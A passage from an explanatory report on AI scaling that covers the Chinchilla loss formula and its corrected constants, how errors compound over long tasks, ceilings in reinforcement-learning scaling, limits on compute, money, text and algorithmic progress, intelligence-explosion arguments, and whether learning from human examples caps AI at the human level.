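- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B and β playing the same roles.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

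The last two terms of the formula together make up the reducible loss, which is the only part that scaling can remove.

The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 7 × 1.4 × 10¹², or 5.9 × 10²³, operations. With the 2022 constants, the formula gives:

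- size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 ≈ 0.085
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 ≈ 0.142
- predicted loss: 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.92

If a developer makes both the model and the data ten times larger, which takes 100 times the computation, the size term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3392, or about 2.2, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.2849, or about 1.9. The reducible loss roughly halves, from 0.227 to 0.113. Each further halving takes another hundredfold increase in computation, or just under three years if training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year.

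Model size and training data both have to grow. An infinitely large model trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of at least about 1.84, so a shortage of data could make the loss plateau well above E.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been getting the balance between model size and training data wrong. Kaplan's team had advised that when the computing budget grew tenfold, model size should grow 5.5 times and data only 1.8 times. The newer results favoured increasing both by about the same factor. Chinchilla used the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the exam benchmark MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. The earlier advice had made scaling look less effective than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes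 that advice to extrapolation from the early stages of training.

The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train smaller models on much more data than this, because a small model is cheaper to run after training.

### How firm are the constants?

The 2022 constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted the data poorly. The original team's fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, as a lead author later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made the fit worse still. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would need about 600,000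 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

| | 2022 constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term, A/N^α | 406.4/N^0.3392 | 482.01/N^0.3478 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 410.7/D^0.2849 | 2,085.43/D^0.3658 |
| Reducible loss, Chinchilla | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss, ten times the size and data | 0.113 | 0.069 |
| Total loss, Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
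| Total loss, ten times the size and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The correction strengthens the case for scaling in one respect, because under the corrected constants a hundredfold increase in computation removes 56% of the reducible loss instead of 50%. The corrected constants also imply that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, in line with the team's other methods, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

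The estimate of the floor is much less certain. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.806 for the larger model, which is below the corrected floor of 1.817 and so impossible for a model of any size under the corrected formula. No one has observed the floor directly. Researchers estimate it by extending a curve far beyond the models they have trained. The floor also depends on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on a different collection of web pages and estimated E at about 1.87.

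Later work mostly supports the practical advice but gives less support to the formula as a forecast. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the recommended balance of size and data still holds after the corrections. The balance stays almost constant as budgets grow because α and β are nearly equal. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models, which fill in many parts of a text over several passes rather than writing from left to right. Their exponents are similar, but they need 2.2 to 6.7 times more data to make the best use of a given budget. The regularity therefore doesn't depend on one way of generating text.

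But a formula that describes past runs well can still predict larger ones badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted to smaller runs, predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in computation widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different law. In one test, the new law's error was about a third of Chinchilla's when predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half when predicting the effect of more data. On the most distant predictions, however, its error was only slightly lower, at 2.32 against 2.46. None of these formulas is reliable enough to show where improvement will end.

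### A floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

Even an exact value of E would not limit what a model can do. If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, the best possible predictor gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on every toss. A more intelligent predictor could not do better, because earlier tosses reveal nothing about the next one. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly interpret E as the unpredictability of natural text. People can continue most sentences in several sensible ways, and no reader could be sure which one the writer chose.

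Average loss also counts every token equally, even though some matter more than others. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.0022. That is about 2% of the improvement that the 2022 formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, yet the model has gone from usually failing at these problems to usually solving them.

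Getting slightly better at predicting commas could lower a model's average loss by the same 0.0022. So although lower loss has tended to come with greater ability, we can't tell from a scaling law which abilities will improve or when.

### Small gains over long chains

Loss measures one token at a time, whereas useful work often takes many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this makes progress look slower than it is. If a single mistake ruins the task, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-step job, a model that gets each step right with probability p has a p^H chance of completing H steps. Setting p^H equal to 0.5 gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

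H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The accuracy gains between rows shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then to 0.09, but the length of task that can be completed with 50% success grows about tenfold each time. When accuracy is high, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

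If errors per step fell with computation as slowly as reducible loss does, each doubling of task length would still take about 100 times more computation. The argument also doesn't establish how far errors can fall. If they have a floor, the formula implies a limit on task length. A model that could never make fewer than one mistake per thousand steps would never get past 693 steps at a 50% success rate, however much computation it had.

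Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, had used the same assumptions in 2023 to reach the opposite conclusion. He emphasised that any constant error rate makes success exponentially less likely as the text gets longer, and one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models produce text one token at a time.) The two arguments share the same mathematics but differ over whether errors per step will keep falling and whether a mistake is fatal.

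### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, regardless of what happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions describe real models with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps.

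The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and at first had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69, so accuracy must have dropped along the way.

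To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the record alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. The models were more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own mistakes, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. One possible reason is that training on text rewards a model for continuing any pattern it finds, including a pattern of errors.

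Larger models handled long records much better. When the record was fully correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. But those models still got worse as more errors were inserted, so increasing model size alone did not fix self-conditioning.

Reasoning before each answer did fix the problem. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Removing old turns from the record helped models that did not reason. Telling models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

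A model can also do better than the formula implies if it corrects its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to about 693. The running-total experiment did not measure this kind of recovery, which matters in jobs such as programming, where people can test and undo changes.

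Sinha and colleagues say that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because in real work the plan can change and several plans may be correct. They also examined published records of agents (models that take actions as well as answering) and estimated that something like self-conditioning accounted for about 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. These estimates are rough because they rest on the researchers' own reading of the records.

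### Computation at answering time

The reasoning models use additional computation after training. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if it must answer at once, it has to fit all of its computation into very few tokens. If it first writes out intermediate results, it can use each one in the next calculation, and the total computation grows with the length of its reasoning. In Sutton's terms, this gives a learned model some of the benefit that Deep Blue got from search.

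To measure the effect, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a version that reasons first, managed over 100. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

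A list of additions is a lenient test, because in theory a network can do many of them in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test by having the models multiply small grids of numbers, which is much harder to divide up. The models couldn't reliably multiply even two grids without reasoning, but they managed considerably longer chains with it.

How a model uses the extra computation matters. It can also produce many separate answers and choose the most common one. Sinha and colleagues tried this voting with a Gemma3 model, giving it about as many tokens as it would have used for written reasoning, and its results improved only slightly. Earlier research had found voting highly competitive in other areas, including mathematics, so its weakness here may be specific to long chains, where each step needs the previous step's result.

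Repeated attempts help more when something can check the answers. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 100 attempts and over 99% in 500. A proof checker can then pick out a correct one. But this works only if the checker is reliable and the model has some chance of success on each attempt.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

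Companies now rely on reinforcement learning to produce models that reason well. Usually, the model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for its o3 model as for o1.

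Their own experiments used over 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems and tracked the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at them that succeeded. An S-curve described the results more reliably than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

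Here R is the pass rate after computation C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling (not the same as the A in the loss formula), C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 2, close to the value the paper gives for its best method. The model reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% with three times that much computation, and 59.6% with ten times as much. Another tenfold increase would add less than half a percentage point, because this curve has a ceiling, unlike the straight lines that people often draw through AI progress.

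But the ceiling depended on the recipe, meaning the full set of choices about how to train. In one experiment, the researchers increased only the numerical precision of the model's final layer. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights had been rounding numbers differently, so they computed slightly different probabilities for each token. Higher precision reduced these differences, and the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula that turned grades into weight updates also raised the ceiling substantially.

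Raising the model's output limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, by contrast, gave it more room to reason. It learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. Larger batches, which use more problems for each update, had the same effect. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, describes model size as the most powerful of these factors.

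Other choices mainly changed how quickly training approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one recipe, then reversed them one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions had similar ceilings. Even the higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was good, although it still helped a larger one. So a choice's effect on the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe and the size of the model.

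The researchers also fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. This is good evidence that developers can foresee a plateau within a given recipe, at least when computation doubles. It is weaker evidence about the exact height of the ceiling. An S-curve has a ceiling by definition, a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and the experiments covered only mathematics and some programming, where a program can check the answers.

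These results count against the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which a developer keeps the same method and only adds computation. They also show that one method's ceiling is a poor guide to the next method's. When the 52% recipe leveled off, there was good reason to think more computation would hardly help it, but nobody could have known from the curve that more precise arithmetic in one layer could add nine points.

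## Can the inputs to scaling keep growing?

Since each halving of a language model's reducible loss takes about a hundred times more computation, steady progress requires computation to grow exponentially. No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, so the growth of every input to scaling must eventually slow.

But slower growth in an input is very different from no growth. The table shows how long a hundredfold increase in computation takes at various growth rates.

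| Growth in computation per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| Fivefold | 2.9 years |
| Fourfold | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |
| 10% | 48 years |
| None | Never |

Slower growth in inputs delays the next gain, perhaps by decades, but only zero growth rules it out. The amount of input needed also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose output grows as the input raised to some power. Naam calculates in an essay on groups of AI agents that doubling the output takes four times the input if the power is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1.

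### Chips and electricity

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, split the growth of computation into two factors. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Together they give growth of about 3.75-fold a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth that the research institute Epoch AI found in the computation used for the largest training runs. Bengio and colleagues give a slightly higher estimate of fivefold.

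Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, data, and the time signals take to pass through a very large model. Electricity was the tightest limit, but the central estimate was still that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. That is 2,000 times the 10²⁶ operations that the largest runs had probably passed by 2025, an increase that would take about five and a half years at fourfold yearly growth. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the roughly one gigawatt that a large nuclear reactor produces.

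Both studies were about whether the growth is technically possible, but someone also has to pay for it. Useful computation may also grow more slowly than the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues point out that as models grow, chips can spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

### Money

Of the inputs to scaling, spending most clearly can't keep growing at its recent rate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made about $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. That was a little over 1% of the roughly $30 trillion the world invests each year in everything from houses to power stations. If the four companies' spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $39 trillion in 2030, more than all the investment in the world today. Its growth was already slower than that in 2025, at roughly two-thirds.

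How much investors will spend on AI depends on what it earns. If AI does more paid work, its revenue can finance more hardware. If revenue disappoints, spending could flatten well before it strains the world's savings. Even then, computation would keep growing as long as each dollar bought 1.5 times as much of it as the year before, but the next hundredfold increase would take about eleven years instead of about three.

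### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would delay AI. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Efficiency improves as researchers run experiments, which also take computation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

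Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the computation used for experiments. β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps.

If β and λ both equal 1, efficiency improves each year by an amount proportional to E. To double efficiency every year, a company has to double its experiments every year. If it holds its experiments constant instead, efficiency rises by the same amount each year. The first doubling might take one year, the next two, and the one after that four. Progress never reaches a ceiling, but it becomes very slow.

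Slower growth in computation therefore slows AI progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing improvement in algorithms. Time horizons and computation both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. The model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if computation took twice as long to double, time horizons would too.

The researchers combined this with OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the harder milestone comes after more years of slower spending growth. Even in this forecast, time horizons keep growing exponentially.

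To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude. The rise slowed somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers do not call the evidence decisive. Their model also assumes that computation, not the number of researchers, limits research, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on existing hardware.

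### Text

Human writing is the input closest to running out. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the central estimate.

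By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, less than a seventh of what Epoch AI thought the electricity supply would allow by 2030. So a developer who followed this rule and trained only on human text would run short of text before electricity.

Running short of text means that the supply stops growing, so developers can still reuse what they have. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, though the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition. More text of the same kind may also barely lower the average loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the part of the loss due to limited data falls from 0.075 with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to about 0.011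 with 300 trillion. This extends the formula a long way, and it may not hold that far.

Developers have also become less dependent on new text since 2024. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computation as pre-training, or more. Models can generate much of this material themselves, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that this works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

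### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers agree that the savings have been large, but their estimates differ widely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training computation needed to match the loss of the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. Whitfill and colleagues infer their rate from time horizons, and Genewein and colleagues cite the other two rates in the table.

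| What researchers measured | Saving per year | Saving if the rate lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Training to match GPT-2's loss | 2.55-fold | 12,000-fold |
| Training to match a 2012 image classifier | 3-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Time horizons of AI agents | 3.5-fold | 276,000-fold |
| Scores across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 60 million-fold |

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance halved about every eight months, but their 95% range was wide, from 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months would reduce the computation needed about 380-fold, while halving every 5 months would reduce it about 17 million-fold.

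Better algorithms can't keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance forever, because some computation will always be needed. Nobody knows how close today's algorithms are to the minimum, and they may be further from it on tasks that models can't yet do. Genewein and colleagues combine a threefold yearly gain from algorithms with the growth in hardware and spending to get about tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still give about 4.5-fold yearly growth (1.5 × 3). This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more computation for experiments, which does not hold in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

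Efficiency gains also make existing abilities cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. AI use could therefore spread widely even if the best systems stopped improving.

### Can AI researchers offset diminishing returns?

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, keeping up its pace of progress will take more and more researchers.

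Genewein and colleagues suggest that once an AI system is as good as a human researcher, a company could add researchers by running more copies. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase in researchers would take about 15 months. They therefore think the increasing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle, provided AI progress doesn't stop before systems become useful researchers.

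More copies help less if they all have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computation. One version of its model implied that labour can easily replace computation, but the version that accounted for useful experiments growing along with the leading AI models implied that the two are needed together.

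Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 0.8%, counting both the direct effect and the help from more capable AI. Efficiency then keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If discovery speeds up by 1.1% instead, progress accelerates, with efficiency rising by a larger percentage each year. Fully automating research is not enough to cause acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

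The paper uses Epoch AI's index of general capability to calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. It roughly estimates that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and its authors think the figure has been rising. In a METR note (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose. They list several bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to die out, but say they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

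Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the comparison is a poor measure of how much faster research is getting, because people use tokens for many things besides starting experiments, and a good idea can be worth more than many routine runs.

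Other evidence suggests a stronger effect. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR examined an acceleration at the AI company Anthropic in late 2025. METR found that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The finding relies on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. The same article describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. These findings are compatible, because AI may be making researchers much more productive while the problems get harder, and some of its help may only maintain the pace.

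### Many agents at once

A lot depends on how much more a large group of AI researchers discovers than a small one. In his second essay, Naam points out that models predicting explosive growth rest on generous assumptions about this. In one model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam finds that in experiments with groups of agents, gains on hard problems grew no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents.

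A hypothetical company has 1,024 AI researchers that take a year to double the efficiency of its software. Each doubling lets the company run twice as many researchers on the same hardware, but the next doubling takes 20% more research.

| Doubling | Time if output is proportional to the number of researchers | Time if output grows with its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 7 months | 1.1 years |
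| 6th | 28 days | 1.7 years |
| 11th | 2 days | 3.1 years |
| 21st | 19 minutes | 12.8 years |

If output is proportional, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into two and a half years. The same company slows down almost from the start if output is logarithmic, even though its research is fully automated.

Naam's evidence comes from a few experiments with current agents, and he says he wishes there were more. Better agents might divide up problems more effectively. He mentions that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, produced OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This one success doesn't show how much 1,000 agents would have achieved. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, so his argument against an explosion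 doesn't predict a plateau.

### Acceleration followed by a plateau

The 19-minute doubling in the table could not happen if training and testing a new model took days. Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time taken by each full round of improvement (the "generation time") shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each round takes at least a month, there are at most twelve rounds a year, however much each one achieves. And if each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential, though possibly very fast.

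The generation time depends on what AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because it needs only a new training run, and the chip production loop has the longest because it needs new factories.

Ord outlines a possible sequence in which human researchers first drive exponential progress, and growth then speeds up as AI takes over more of their work and shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady rate. Finally it slows and levels off, completing an S-curve. Ord thinks it could level off for many reasons, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, training data or the AI that began the process. Some of these would stop progress well below the highest intelligence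 physically possible.

Genewein and colleagues also think AI could accelerate its own development, but they expect obstacles to bend the curve of progress into an S-shape before it could reach infinity. They don't know when this would happen, but they think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if many systems work together. How much AI is speeding up its own development at a given time therefore doesn't show whether it has a ceiling or is near one.

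### Physical limits

Landauer's principle is one of the physical limits that Genewein and colleagues list, and the easiest to compare with present machines. Under this principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less than this minimum.

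Ordinary silicon chips will reach their limits much earlier. In 2023 Anson Ho and two colleagues estimated that today's chip technology could become at most about 200 times more energy-efficient than it was then. Epoch AI has found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. At that rate they would reach that limit in about 16 years, and further gains would need a different kind of hardware.

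Energy supply leaves even more room. The Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, 170 million times what a one-gigawatt data centre uses. A single training run could not realistically use all of that sunlight, but if it did so at the efficiency set by Landauer's principle, it could do about 40 trillion times as much computation as a one-gigawatt data centre full of H100s in the same time. Fourfold yearly growth would still use up this margin in about 23 years.

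Physical limits therefore prevent training compute from growing at its recent rate much past 2050, at least on Earth. Human-level or far more capable machines could still be possible within those limits, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

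## Does learning from human examples cap AI at the human level?

Language models learn mainly from what people have written, and some critics conclude that they can at best match the people who wrote it, however much computation they get. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) found little earlier discussion of the question and argued that a system can surpass humans by imitating them.

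"The human level" is ambiguous. A system that matched both the best cardiologist and the best tax lawyer would have a wider range of expertise than any one person, without doing anything people can't already do. The more serious claim is that AI that learns from human examples could never do a task better than the best person at it, or discover something nobody knows.

### The case for a ceiling

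Eunice Yiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, defended a version of this claim in 2023, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* summarises their work. They describe language models as a "cultural technology" which, like writing, passes on what people already know. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

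1. A language model learns passively, from a fixed record of what people have written and pictured.
2. Training rewards it for matching the patterns in that record.
3. The record leaves out discoveries that nobody has made yet. People make those by acting on the world and finding out what happens.
4. A model in training does not act on the world, so it can pass on discoveries but can't make them.

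In one experiment, people and five language models chose between everyday objects, based on descriptions, to solve a problem. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot does the job. Children aged three to seven chose workable objects 85% of the time and adults 95%, while the models ranged from 8% to 75%. The models came much closer to people when asked which objects normally go together.

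Those were 2023 models, and their scores varied too widely for the type of training alone to explain the failures. The title of the researchers' paper refers to things that models cannot do "(Yet)". However, the argument doesn't depend on the teapot example. It fails only if matching the record requires more than human ability, or if models can learn from something besides the record.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

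Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text is harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies the primes 89 and 97 and writes down the product followed by the two primes: 8,633, 89, 97. To predict 89 after reading only 8,633, a model must factor a number that the author got by multiplying. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits each in an instant, but no known method would let ordinary computers recover them from the product in a lifetime.

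Scientific papers have the same feature, because they report the results of experiments. A contributor to *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an online discussion, gives results sections as an example of text that takes more than human ability to predict. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested something close to this in 2024. They took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers, made a copy of each with altered results, and asked language models and 171 human experts which version was real. The models chose correctly 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%. The models had run no experiments, so they must have learned regularities in the published literature that the experts used less well.

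*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's data to discover that the planets move in ellipses. Existing data can therefore contain evidence for a discovery that nobody has made yet, which weakens the premise that discovery always needs new data from the world.

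None of this guarantees that training will produce the extra ability. Lists of products of primes are rare, so a model that can't factor numbers has almost the same average loss as one that can. An excellent predictor would also reproduce human mistakes. If an essay begins with a muddled argument, the most likely continuation is also muddled, even if the model could have written something better.

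### Pooling imperfect sources

Chess is a convenient test of whether a model that only imitates players can outplay them, because ratings measure each player's skill. *Transcendence* (2024) trained models only on the games of weak players and found that some of the models played better than anyone in their training data.

The method depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. At temperature T, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in some position. The other 60% might split equally among three blunders, or all make the same one.

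| Temperature | Chance of the best move, errors split three ways | Chance of the best move, everyone makes the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

At temperature 1 the model plays like a random member of the group. At a low temperature it plays the group's most popular move, which works like a vote. The vote cancels errors that differ from player to player but strengthens errors that most players share.

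The chess models learned from games on the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. At a temperature of 0.001, both reached a rating of around 1,500. The first model's 500-point advantage over a player rated 1,000 means an expected score of about 95%. But a third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players. The paper attributes this to a lack of diversity among stronger players, who choose more similar moves, so that a vote among them removes fewer scattered errors.

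The failure suggests that pooling works less well as the sources improve, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use it to get superhuman ability from expert writing. A rating of 1,500 is ordinary for an amateur, so the result isn't direct evidence about surpassing the best people. *Transcendence* describes the effect as the removal of errors and offers no evidence that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning. The result does refute the simplest form of the ceiling claim, because the models learned only from human examples yet beat every player who supplied them.

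### Learning from results

A system that learns from results can do without human examples. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from the rules, without any human games. For each board position, a neural network gave every move a probability and estimated who would win. A search guided by the network then tried about 1,600 continuations and usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training adjusted the network's probabilities to match the search's choices and its estimates to match the eventual winner, and the improved network then guided a better search.

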